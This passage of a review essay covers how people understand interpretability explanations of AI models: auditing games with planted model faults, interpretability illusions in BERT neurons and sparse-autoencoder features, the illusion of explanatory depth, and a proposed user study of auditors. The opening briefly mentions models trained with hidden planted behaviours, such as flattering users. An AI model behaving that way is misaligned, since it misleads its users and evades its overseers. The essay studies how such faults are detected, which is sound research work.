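The agent could pass this test with only a partial understanding of a model, because it made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any one of them was right. An auditor who gives a company a list of ten possible faults, one of them real, has been useful but doesn't yet know what is wrong with the model. Even a single correct guess, such as "it flatters users", describes the model's behavior but doesn't show which parts cause it or what would happen if someone disabled them.

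Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal states, whereas a fault that emerged in ordinary training might be more spread out.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently misled it, since they suggest a range that the arithmetic doesn't produce.

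The researchers collected many such experiments and had Claude Opus 4.8 predict their results. It read what Gemma had written and a proposed change to the prompt, then judged whether the change would affect the behaviour. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's internal states, including a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions. They also didn't help when the experiments were on a second model instead of Gemma, or when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

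The tools sometimes led the predictor to the right answer, but this was offset by cases where they misled it or missed what mattered. The tools' descriptions nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that made a difference.

This explains how the same kind of tool can help in an audit and fail in this experiment. An auditor who sees a feature for AI governance can ask the model about that topic and discover the rest, while a predictor needs to know what depends on what. The experiment did not allow activation patching, because changing the model's states would come close to running the test itself, so it provides little evidence about people who can intervene. It also involved no human predictors, but it suggests that an auditor who can find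 a model's fault may still be unable to predict the model's behaviour.

### Patterns that vanish in another dataset

People can also misread a feature after seeing too narrow a sample of what activates it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels were about characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

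A researcher who had used only the Quora questions would have been confident that this was a neuron for song titles. The pattern was there in the sentences, so more careful reading wouldn't have helped. Across four collections of text, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

They also tried random directions, which combine all 768 numbers in BERT's internal state with arbitrary weights. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found one in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, and 14 per cent of the sets chosen at random. BERT gives similar sentences similar internal states, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. A pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents anything.

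Later work partly confirms this. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers (2024)* argues that the illusion may not arise for neurons that promote one specific next word, because they behave consistently in text from several sources, but concedes that it could still occur. The 2026 findings that most neurons have one main function also suggest that the problem is less severe for single neurons in newer models than in BERT.

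The evidence of a similar illusion is stronger for sparse autoencoder features. Several research teams had looked for "reasoning features" by choosing those that are much more active on text containing step-by-step reasoning. But such text also contains more words like "wait" and "but". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text with no reasoning in it. This activated between 45 and 90 per cent of the supposed reasoning features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For the remaining features they examined, a language model could write non-reasoning text that activated them, and could paraphrase reasoning so that it no longer did. None met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

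Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose that a model's internal state during reasoning is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction for a recurring word such as "wait", and g is everything else about the reasoning, spread over many other directions and different in every text. Suppose the autoencoder has one pattern for each direction. The sparsity penalty λ‖z‖₁ then reduces every pattern's strength by λ/2, or to zero if it was smaller than that. If a and b are both 1, λ is 0.2 and there are 400 other directions, the strength of "wait" falls only from 1 to 0.9. The others have a typical strength of 0.05, so the penalty removes about 95 per cent of them, and the autoencoder loses most of the reasoning while keeping the word. Real autoencoders are more complicated, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, but the example shows how a feature can reliably accompany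 reasoning without representing it.

Looking only at the strongest examples is also risky because they may not show everything a feature responds to. One feature in SAEfarer seemed to be about the Space Shuttle, judging by the text that activated it most, but it also responded more weakly to "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space.

A whole circuit can also be misleading if slightly different data would have led researchers to a different one. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation (2025)* warns that relying on single, unstable results can make people unjustifiably confident that a model is safe.

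### Do experts trust the display too much?

Experts can misuse good evidence, whereas in the cases above the evidence itself was misleading. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use popular explanation tools, including SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises the study as showing that even data scientists and machine learning engineers took the tools' charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to uncover problems with the data or the model. The charts seemed to encourage quick judgments instead of analysis.

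Later work gives this some support. In an experiment reported in *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors* (Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues, 2025), a few graduate students who had been taught to use such tools still misunderstood them. One presented the SHAP values for the top row of pixels in a photograph as a long, uninformative list of numbers. But such mistakes were not common.

It is less clear whether experts over-trust mechanistic explanations. The five students who used SAEfarer were fairly critical of its features, but they specialized in this kind of tool and knew researchers wanted their opinion of it. Busy data scientists who use a feature browser as one step in their work might be less careful.

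In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff and colleagues showed people sentences in which colours marked how important each word was to a model, then asked them to judge that importance. The colours already gave the answer, but people's responses also depended on irrelevant things, such as the word's length.

This could easily apply to features too, because tools often display them in much the same way. SAEfarer, for example, draws a coloured line under each token to show how active the feature is. A reader might notice a long technical term and overlook the short word next to it that the feature responds to. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with feature displays, where they can measure the correct answer exactly.

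### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists have good evidence that people often can't tell when they have misunderstood something. If they could, they would make fewer of these mistakes. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a study in which participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms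 more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

The effect has held up well. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

Chromik and colleagues list several likely reasons why people don't notice gaps in their understanding. People may confuse being able to name the parts of a system with knowing how the parts work. They can easily check whether they remember the capital of France, but they have no clear way to tell when an explanation is complete. Most people also rarely practise explaining complicated things, so they seldom discover the gaps.

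The first cause looks especially relevant to mechanistic explanations, which give readers many names to learn. A person who can point to "the head that copies the previous token" may feel they know how the circuit works. A feature's label can give the same feeling even when it is uninformative. For example, *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* reports that 101 features in 18 different layers shared the label "plural nouns".

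Some of the fall in ratings may come from people reinterpreting the question rather than discovering their ignorance. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can also mean "How do I use it?" People who say they understand a zip may mean that they can do one up. When a researcher then asks for the mechanism, they realise what the question meant and lower their rating. Similarly, an auditor who says they understand a model may mean that they know how to get good answers from it. A researcher who wants to know whether the auditor understands the mechanism should say so before asking for the first rating.

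### Is a feeling of understanding worth anything?

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that the feeling that an explanation makes sense often comes from hindsight bias and overconfidence. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think they could have predicted it, and an explanation that fits the outcome then seems obviously right. False explanations can produce this feeling as easily as true ones, so the feeling is poor evidence of understanding.

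Interpretability researchers usually know the outcome before they look for an explanation. If a model answers "Paris" and a feature for France is active, the feature seems to explain the answer. It is harder to predict which of a hundred active features will change the answer when someone switches it off.

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* suggests that the illusion also affects scientific thinking, and argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists are no less prone to it than the people who overrated their knowledge of zips. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) likewise suggests that formal scientists may not be so different from laypeople, whose explanations are coarse and full of gaps.

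Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, is more optimistic. All scientific explanations are incomplete, and scientists who treat theirs as provisional aren't necessarily under any illusion. They can expose the illusions they do have by preregistering their studies, which includes writing down their predictions before collecting data. Researchers studying a neural network can do this easily by recording, before they run a patch, which answer the explanation predicts and what result would count against it.

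Feelings of understanding can still be useful despite Trout's argument, because people who feel confused by an explanation have a reason to ask more questions. The main danger is that people who think they already understand may stop looking. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may mistake information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge. If so, a chatbot that explains a circuit on request could make its users more confident without teaching them much.

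### The illusion with explanations of AI

Chromik and colleagues tested whether AI explanations produce the illusion. Their participants took the part of private lenders who see an AI's estimate of the risk that a borrower will miss a payment. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 100. SHAP explained each estimate as a sum:

estimated risk = 32% + contributions of the borrower's characteristics

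The 32 per cent is the average risk in the data. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a table, with blue and red shading for characteristics that lowered or raised the risk. They could load more requests or invent a borrower and see the estimate.

Forty people took part on a video call with a researcher, and 107 took part online without one. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI. Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points during the study.

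| Average self-rating after ... | With a researcher (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing estimates without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made online participants feel they understood the model better. But by the end, 63 per cent of people in the supervised study and 72 per cent of those online rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations.

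The test had eight questions. Six asked people to place a borrower's estimated risk in one of five ranges, and two asked them to pick the highest or lowest of three borrowers. Someone who guessed every answer would get 1.87 right on average (6/5 + 2/3). The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66. Someone who knew one answer and guessed the other seven would average about the same.

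Counting near misses as wrong probably makes people's understanding look worse than it was. The supervised group's answers were about one range away from the correct one on average, so many people may have had a rough idea of how the model behaved. It is also impossible to say how much the explanations helped, because everyone who took the test had seen them.

Writing an explanation made the supervised group noticeably less confident, as in the original experiments, but had no reliable effect on the online group. Online participants also felt as confident as before after taking the test, even though they got most of its eight questions wrong. Their confidence ratings fell only after the researchers showed them their results.

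Effort may be one reason the two groups differed, since the supervised participants spent nearly 11 minutes writing their explanations and the online participants less than 7. If so, asking people to explain a model in their own words can make them more realistic about how well they understand it, but only if they take the task seriously, and someone who skims an explanation at work probably won't. Telling people which answers they got wrong lowered their ratings of their own understanding in both groups. This is weaker evidence of the illusion, however, because almost anyone would lower their rating after a bad mark, whether or not they could see what they had misunderstood.

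SHAP does not describe a model's internal parts, so these results don't transfer directly to mechanistic explanations. Unfamiliar material might even make people more modest about their understanding. When Lincroft and colleagues asked philosophy students for their view of interpretability techniques after the logit lens workshop, several declined to give one, and PatchLens users' self-ratings were not far from their scores. But SHAP and simplified mechanistic explanations share a weakness. A SHAP table shows how much each characteristic contributed for one borrower but does not show how the characteristics interact, so a rule that fits several rows may fail for the next one. A short list of labelled features also leaves out interactions, and its familiar words could make readers feel that they have understood more than the list contains.

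### Can developers explain a model to someone else?

Nurses and patients will rarely see a model's features or SHAP values unless a developer shows them. Their understanding therefore depends on what the developer writes and whether the developer can tell when an explanation is too difficult for them.

Abba Omar and colleagues tested this with 124 graduate students in a course on software engineering and machine learning, most of whom had already worked in industry. The students had to explain a model that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In the scenario, nurses or volunteers would use the model on a smartphone in mobile clinics and people's homes. The students had two lectures and a practical class on explanation methods, then spent about eight hours on the task.

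Each student received one of six versions of a policy to follow, all of which required clear and accessible explanations. The longer versions also listed detailed requirements, including language that someone with an eighth-grade education could read. Some versions stated a purpose for the policy, such as preserving people's dignity.

The researchers judged that only 2 per cent of the students wrote explanations that were clear and accessible to end users. Neither the longer policy nor the stated purpose made a difference. Most students said they were writing for doctors or nurses, and about half for patients. Yet 79 per cent reported a Cohen's kappa score, a measure of agreement that few patients will have heard of. Nearly all highlighted parts of the retina image, often without explaining how to read the highlighting. One of the few accessible explanations compared the system to a helpful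 friend who sorts pictures.

The researchers had expected much simpler explanations, since a nurse or patient mainly needs to know what the rating means, that it could be wrong and what to do next. The students instead explained what they themselves found important, using the methods they had just learned. The machine learning experts on the research team understood these explanations, but the other members did not.

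The students also misjudged their own work. Thirty-one claimed to have evidence that their explanations were clear and accessible, but the researchers agreed with only two of them. One student thought the language on their page was "very plain", but the researchers considered the page inaccessible to patients. This is much like the illusion of explanatory depth, except that the students overestimated other people's understanding rather than their own.

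Some of this may be due to the setting. The students had learned nothing about eye disease or how clinicians talk to patients, and people handing in homework have a reason to say they met the requirements. The researchers knew far more about the subject and admit they may have judged more harshly than patients or nurses would have, but they did not ask any patients or nurses.

Professional developers would usually know their users better, but mechanistic explanations would probably be harder to pass on than the ones in this experiment. Highlighting on a photograph points to something a nurse can see, whereas a developer explaining a circuit first has to explain what its parts are. Developers could test the explanation on a few of its intended users, but hardly any of the students recognised that they might need to.

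## What would a study have to show?

Researchers who design explanations of AI rarely test them on the people meant to use them. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 mentioned something like a user evaluation or human feedback in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues reviewed those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the total, included a test of the method on people.

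The true share is probably higher. The search looked for "human" or "user" close before one of a few words, such as "test", "trial" or "interview". The list left out "study", so the search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7 per cent. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, of which only about one in five reported testing their method with users.

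Many of the existing tests show little. Some papers just asked people whether they found the method explainable, yes or no. Others compared it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts.

### A study that started from a theory

Rabiza asked for user studies combined with a theory of understanding. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, had already run one, though not on a mechanistic explanation. Their 30 participants saw a flowchart of how Austria's employment algorithm would score a fictional job-seeker called Hannah. Some read written notes on the flowchart, some heard a researcher talk them through it, and some clicked buttons to reveal the text. They then estimated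 other job-seekers' chances, judged whether the decisions were fair, and explained why the algorithm would rate two similar people differently. (One was a woman with caring duties and the other a man without.)

The theory came from the education researchers Wiggins and McTighe. They hold that people who understand something can explain it, interpret it, apply it, take a critical perspective on it, empathise with other people's views of it, and reflect on their own. Schmude and colleagues sorted the answers into themes twice, first without the theory and then with it.

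The theory helped the researchers draw distinctions that their first sorting had missed and categorise emotional responses, which a quiz would not have measured. Participants who were looking for work tended to empathise with the people being scored, while those who had never dealt with the employment agency tended to discuss how the agency should use the algorithm. Nobody showed all six facets, but several people combined up to four in one answer.

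However, the six facets had no clear place for strong value judgements, such as the view that algorithms don't belong in this field. The researchers also couldn't always tell whether a participant understood the algorithm or the employment system around it. This ambiguity would be a serious problem in a study of mechanistic explanations, because someone can empathise with a rejected job-seeker without knowing anything about how the algorithm produced the score.

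The design had limits too. People who heard the spoken explanation showed some facets more often, but they also spoke more, so they had more chances to do so. Every participant received an explanation, so we can't tell what they would have said without one. They couldn't look back at the flowchart during the tasks, so some may have understood it and then forgotten it.

The six abilities that Speith and colleagues describe are a better starting point for testing a mechanistic explanation. Researchers can check several of them, such as predicting and intervening, by running the model.

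### Why not just ask people whether they understand?

A questionnaire is much quicker than a test. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues developed one with 1,440 participants in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025). In their paper, a "feature" is a column of data, such as an applicant's credit score, rather than a pattern inside a model. People rate how much they agree with eight or nine statements, including "I know what this feature measures" and "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome".

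The researchers consulted experts and laypeople about the scale's wording, then used half of the main sample to choose the statements and the other half to check the result. In both halves, the answers fell into two groups, one about what the feature means and one about whether it belongs in the prediction. Rossberg and colleagues contrast their scale with earlier questionnaires such as the System Causability Scale, which was designed for quickly rating a whole explanation.

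But consistent answers show only that the statements measure the same thing, which Rossberg and colleagues acknowledge is people's perception of their own understanding. If someone adapted the scale to features inside a model, a person who was sure what the label "plural nouns" meant would score high even if the feature responded only to plural nouns in algebra. The statements about fairness cause another problem, because someone who understood that a hiring system used age, and objected to that, would score lower than someone who had never thought about it.

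Ratings alone are also likely to make an explanation look better than it is. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) concludes that explanations raise people's subjective understanding. Their effect on trust is less clear, since only about half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanation, or with a randomly generated one, found an increase. Ratings are worth collecting, but alongside a test.

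### Testing the explanation first

*Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) argues that researchers should make the outputs of explainable AI testable, as they do with scientific explanations. The paper focuses mainly on scientists who use AI to learn about the world, but its argument also applies to people who want to understand the AI itself.

Their example is scurvy. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons were an effective remedy, and from 1797 the British navy gave its sailors a daily ration. The remedy then kept failing for more than a century, and nobody knew why. People had boiled the juice to preserve it, stored it in copper tubes, or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. The discovery of vitamin C explained the failures and led to a cheap synthetic version.

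A test of whether people understand a mechanism should include cases where the mechanism and a simple rule of thumb lead to different answers. For example, "lemons cure scurvy" was a good rule until someone changed how the juice was prepared. A person who knew about vitamin C could have asked whether the change affected the vitamin.

Boge and Mosig's demand concerns the explanation, so meeting it is only the first step. Researchers should test the explanation against the model, and then test whether people can use it. If they skip the first test and people do badly, they won't know whether the explanation was wrong or people couldn't use it. The explanation must also be specific enough for an experiment to prove it wrong, unlike "The model takes the context into account", which is consistent with almost any result.

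### One auditor and one circuit

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation relative to a target group, a context and a goal. A study should therefore begin by naming who needs the explanation and what they have to decide.

Suppose an insurance company uses a language model to draft letters from case files. An auditor with no training in machine learning has to decide which drafts a person must check before they go out. The model contains the circuit that continues repeated sequences, so it may copy a misspelled name. The study asks whether an explanation of this circuit helps auditors pick the right drafts. The explanation could come with a simple drawing and read as follows:

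> When the model reaches a word that appeared earlier, it becomes more likely to write whatever followed that word last time. Two parts do this. The first labels each word with the word before it. The second finds an earlier word whose label matches the current word, and copies that earlier word.

A comparison group would read a placebo explanation, which is plausible but false:

> When the model writes a name, it is more likely to write the one that appears most often in the file. Two parts of the model cause this. The first labels each name with a count of how often it has appeared. The second finds the highest count and copies the name it belongs to.

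The two texts have the same structure and nearly the same length. Before showing them to anyone, the researchers would have to patch states and switch off the two parts to confirm that the first text is true of this model and the second is not. If they found that the model also boosts frequent names, the second text would be partly true and they would need a different placebo.

The table gives one sample question for each ability. The questions involve a customer named Mara Quill, whose surname someone has misspelled as "Quilt".

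| Ability | Sample question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | In the drawing, "Quilt" carries a note that reads "Mara". What does the note mean? | "Mara" came just before "Quilt" |
| Assessing | In file 1, the only misspelling comes after "Mara". In file 2, it comes after "Ms". Both drafts begin "Dear Mara". Which draft needs checking more? | The draft from file 1 |
| Predicting | A file contains "Ms Quill" three times and "Mara Quilt" once. The draft begins "Dear Mara". Which surname is the model more likely to write next? | Quilt |
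| Intervening | You can't correct the surname in the file. What else could you change to make "Quilt" less likely? | The word "Mara" before it |
| Explaining | An engineer switches off the first part but not the second. Why does the copying stop? | The second part has no notes to search |
| Designing | How would the parts have to change so that they copy a surname only if the title and first name both match? | The first would have to record two words, and the second would have to match both |

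The prediction question serves the same purpose as the boiled lemon juice. Common sense and the placebo explanation both give people a reason to choose "Quill", which is correct and more frequent. Only someone who has understood the faithful explanation has a reason to choose "Quilt".

A real test would need several questions of each kind. Everyone would get the same questions on assessing, predicting and intervening, and the researchers would take the correct answers from the model's actual behaviour. They would therefore have to use names that are single tokens for the model, since the circuit works on tokens and the explanation is in terms of words.

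The other three kinds of question mention the two parts, so people who have read no explanation can't answer them. The placebo group would get its own versions, which the researchers would mark against the placebo text. For example, the note on "Quill" in that group's drawing would read "3". These questions test whether people understand the explanation they read, while the shared questions test whether they understand the model. Someone in the placebo group could get full marks on the questions about the explanation and do badly on the shared ones.

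The researchers should also pick the files at random from those in which two spellings compete. Using only files where the circuit determines the model's answer would test the explanation on its best examples. In some files, other parts of the model will outweigh the circuit, and people who rely on the explanation should lose marks on those files, because the auditor will encounter them too. Some questions should involve a kind of content that the training examples didn't cover, such as policy numbers.

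### Before, after and two weeks later

Every participant should answer some of the shared questions before reading anything. Many people have seen a phone suggest a word they typed earlier, so they may already guess that a model copies. Lincroft and colleagues gave no such pre-test.

Pre-test scores are hard to compare with later scores if the later questions are harder or easier, as seems to have happened in Zhao and colleagues' study of language models, fairness and diversity. Researchers can solve this by writing three sets of questions and varying the order in which people get them.

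The explanation should stay on the screen during the first test, so that the test doesn't measure memory. Two weeks later, participants would answer the third set, the first half without the explanation and the second half with it. Testing with the explanation is closer to real work, because an auditor could normally look it up. Testing without it matters because people look something up only if they remember that it might be relevant.

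After each question with two options, people would state how likely they were to be right, from 50 per cent for a guess to 100 per cent for certainty. The researchers could then calculate

overconfidence = average confidence − percentage of correct answers

A group that was 85 per cent confident on average but got 60 per cent of its answers right would be overconfident by 25 percentage points. Asking participants to state their confidence as a percentage avoids the rough conversion that the PatchLens study needed.

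The questions shouldn't use words that only one group has seen, as the question about "weights" did in the PatchLens study. People who have read neither explanation should try the questions first and point out anything unfamiliar.

### Why three groups?

If auditors do better with an explanation than without one, it may be because any extra text, regardless of its content, makes people try harder or look more closely at the examples.

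In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) separated these possibilities in a different setting. They asked 189 people in the United States to choose the best age for fictional people to claim Social Security, the state pension. During practice, everyone saw the correct ages after answering. A third also read a useful explanation, for instance that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Another third read an empty one, for instance that filing at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run. Then all three groups took a test without help.

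| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Empty explanation | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Useful explanation | 2.95 | 2.52 |

People given useful explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than people given empty ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave the explanations, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference. The advantage over no explanation was less certain, because it was statistically significant for the bonuses people earned for accurate answers but not for their errors (p = 0.07). Useful explanations would have looked more clearly effective than they were if the study had compared them only with empty ones.

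Shymanski and colleagues used empty explanations and think false ones are generally unsuitable as a baseline. A false explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation, so doing better than people who read one proves little. The third group in the auditor study addresses this by showing how people do with neither text. A false explanation also lets a study test whether people benefit more from a true account of the mechanism than from a convincing invention, which an empty one can't do. This matters because a feature's label can be both clear and wrong.

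The placebo has to be as believable as the real explanation. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), which tested doctors and students, dealt with this by separately varying whether an explanation was faithful to the model and whether it aligned with what people know about the subject. This was possible because the models and explanations were invented. In the auditor study, a small pilot group could rate both texts for clarity and plausibility without knowing which was true, and the researchers could revise them until the ratings were similar.

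Another option is to give the placebo group a true explanation of a different circuit. Its content wouldn't help with the files, so any benefit would have to come from having something to read. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) gave judges written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. The explanations made the judges more confident but no more accurate, and a placebo showed that the added confidence came from the presence of text rather than its content. The judges were language models, though, so this isn't evidence about people.

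Whichever placebo they use, the researchers should tell that group the truth after the last test. Otherwise some auditors would go back to work with a false belief about a system they oversee.

### What the results would mean

The researchers should write down in advance how they will read the results, including patterns they hope not to find.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The faithful group predicts best, but the placebo group is equally confident | The explanation taught people about the model, but confidence is no guide to whether an explanation is true |
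| The faithful and placebo groups predict equally well, and better than the group with no explanation | Thinking about repeated names helped, and the true mechanism added nothing |
| The faithful group predicts no better than the group with no explanation, and the placebo group does worse | The false explanation misled people, and the true one taught them nothing useful |
| Both groups can explain what they read, but all three groups predict equally well | People understood the explanations, but this didn't help them understand the model |
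| The faithful group predicts best at first, but loses its lead two weeks later when the text is missing | People could use the explanation but didn't remember it |

The first pattern would be good evidence that the explanation works, but not that auditors understand the model well enough. Suppose the faithful group found 60 per cent of the drafts that needed checking and the others found 45 per cent. The explanation would have helped, but auditors would still be missing 40 per cent of those drafts. The company should therefore decide beforehand what result it needs. For instance, it might require auditors to find 90 per cent of these drafts while sending no more than a set number of good ones for checking.

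### Where the theories would disagree

Philosophers would interpret some results differently. Suppose the files contained few cases like Mara Quilt's, so the placebo group picked the right drafts almost as often as the faithful group. Strevens would deny that the placebo group understood why the model copies names, because the explanation they were given was false. Páez could accept that they understood the model well enough for this job. Adding more files in which counting names gives the wrong answer would narrow the disagreement, because the placebo group would start to fail by Páez's standard too.

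Or suppose the faithful group predicted and intervened well but couldn't say why the second part needs the first. Strevens and Lipton agree that people can understand an orrery without being able to explain it in words, so they might also credit this group with understanding. Ylikoski's standard for science, which requires people to communicate what they understand, would count against the group.

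Another possibility is that these people had learned only the first sentence of the explanation. To test this, a fourth group could read only that sentence. If this group did equally well on the shared questions, knowing about the two parts would add nothing to the auditor's decision, though a developer who wanted to stop the copying might still need to know about them.

People might instead explain both parts correctly but choose the wrong drafts. Khalifa could still count their knowledge of the explanation as understanding, and Buschmeier and colleagues would call it comprehension without enabledness. The company wouldn't need to decide between these views, because on either one the explanation would have failed to prepare auditors for their decision.

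A single score would hide these differences. Researchers should report each ability separately, along with how faithful the explanation was, so that readers with different theories can draw their own conclusions.

### How many people would it take?

The PatchLens study gives a basis for an estimate. With 61 people, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 2.20 questions out of 13 between its two groups. The difference it observed was 1.22. The smallest detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so detecting 1.22 would take

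61 × (2.20 / 1.22)² ≈ 61 × 3.3 ≈ 200 people

That is about 100 in each group, or 300 for three groups. If one person in five didn't return for the delayed test, the researchers would have to recruit 375.

These figures assume that scores on the new test would vary about as much as they did in the PatchLens study. Planning around 1.22 is also risky because that estimate was very uncertain. It would be better to plan around the smallest difference that would matter to the company. If that were one question out of 13, the study would need about 295 people across two groups.

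Adjusting for pre-test scores reduces the number of participants a study needs. If pre-test and post-test scores have a correlation of r, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by about 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.6, a study that would otherwise need 200 people would need about 128.

Small studies of experts have the opposite problem. A study that split twenty auditors into two groups of ten could reliably detect a difference between the groups only if it was at least about 3.8 questions out of 13. Only an extremely effective explanation would make that much difference, so the study could easily miss the effect of a useful one.

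Even a large study wouldn't show which individual auditors understand the model. One person's score on the PatchLens test had a standard error of about 1.5 questions, so someone who got 8 out of 13 might have a true score anywhere from 5 to 11. Averages over 100 people are much more precise, but a company that wanted to certify individual auditors would need a considerably longer test.

### When can researchers say there is no difference?

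Researchers may hope to show that there is no difference, for example that an explanation works as well for novices as for experts. Eidt and Feldhus drew roughly this conclusion from ELIA's 18 students. But a study with so few people will often miss a real difference, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that none exists.

To support a claim of equivalence, researchers have to set a margin before they collect the data, which is the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, say one question out of 13. They then calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the groups, and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −1 and +1. This amounts to two tests, one ruling out that novices do worse by more than the margin and the other that they do better by more than the margin.

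The PatchLens result would not show equivalence within a margin of one question, because its interval extends well beyond that. Lincroft and colleagues rightly claimed neither an advantage nor equivalence. With the same spread of scores and that margin, researchers would need about 320 people in two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence, even if there were no difference.

A study can fail to show either a difference or equivalence. Shymanski and colleagues asked people how much the explanations had helped them. The ratings of useful and empty explanations did not differ significantly (p = 0.09), but the test for equivalence within half a point on a seven-point scale was not significant either (p = 0.42). The study therefore didn't settle whether people rate the two kinds of explanation differently.

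A margin that is too wide makes equivalence easy to claim. Shymanski and colleagues concluded that empty explanations were equivalent to none, using a margin of half a year of error. But the useful explanations reduced error by only 0.35 years compared with no explanation, so under that margin even their benefit might be too small to matter. In the auditor study, the margin should depend on the decision being made, for example on how many extra misspelled letters the company would tolerate.

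Lukassen and colleagues also set a range of negligible effects in advance, and required 95 per cent of the probability to fall within it before calling an effect negligible. In one comparison, only 35 per cent did, so their finding of no improvement in accuracy there is not evidence that the explanations had no effect.

A related mistake is to conclude that one type of explanation works better than another because only the first had a statistically significant effect. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) randomly assigned people to receive no explanation or one of three types. Only interval counterfactuals, which give ranges of values that would have changed the model's output, significantly improved both understanding and trust compared with no explanation. The other two types might have fallen just short of significance, so the researchers would have to compare the types with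 each other to show that interval counterfactuals were better.

### Cost, realism and the next model

Such a study is affordable if it recruits members of the public. Lincroft and colleagues paid $12 for a session of about an hour. At that rate, 375 people would cost $4,500 and a half-hour follow-up with 300 of them would cost another $1,800. The recruitment site's fees would add to that, and the researchers' own time would probably cost more than all of this.

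Auditors are more expensive and harder to find than office workers who check documents for a living. The researchers could test explanations on the office workers first, then test only the helpful ones on auditors. Automated judges could remove bad explanations before the office workers see them.

The objection that the study is artificial is harder to answer. Participants would have plenty of time, a short text and a single circuit to consider, and they would know they were being tested. An auditor at work might have 200 drafts to check in a morning. The study could therefore show that people can use the explanation under good conditions, but not that auditors would use it at work. To test that, the company could give the explanation to a randomly chosen half of its auditors and count the misspelled letters each half lets through.

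A study of one small circuit is also weak evidence about mechanistic explanations in general. This circuit has two parts, and most circuits in large models are much messier. Researchers could repeat the study with circuits of five, ten and twenty parts and see at what size people's predictions stop improving. That would be more informative than a yes-or-no answer on whether people understand mechanistic explanations, since the answer may depend mostly on the circuit's size.

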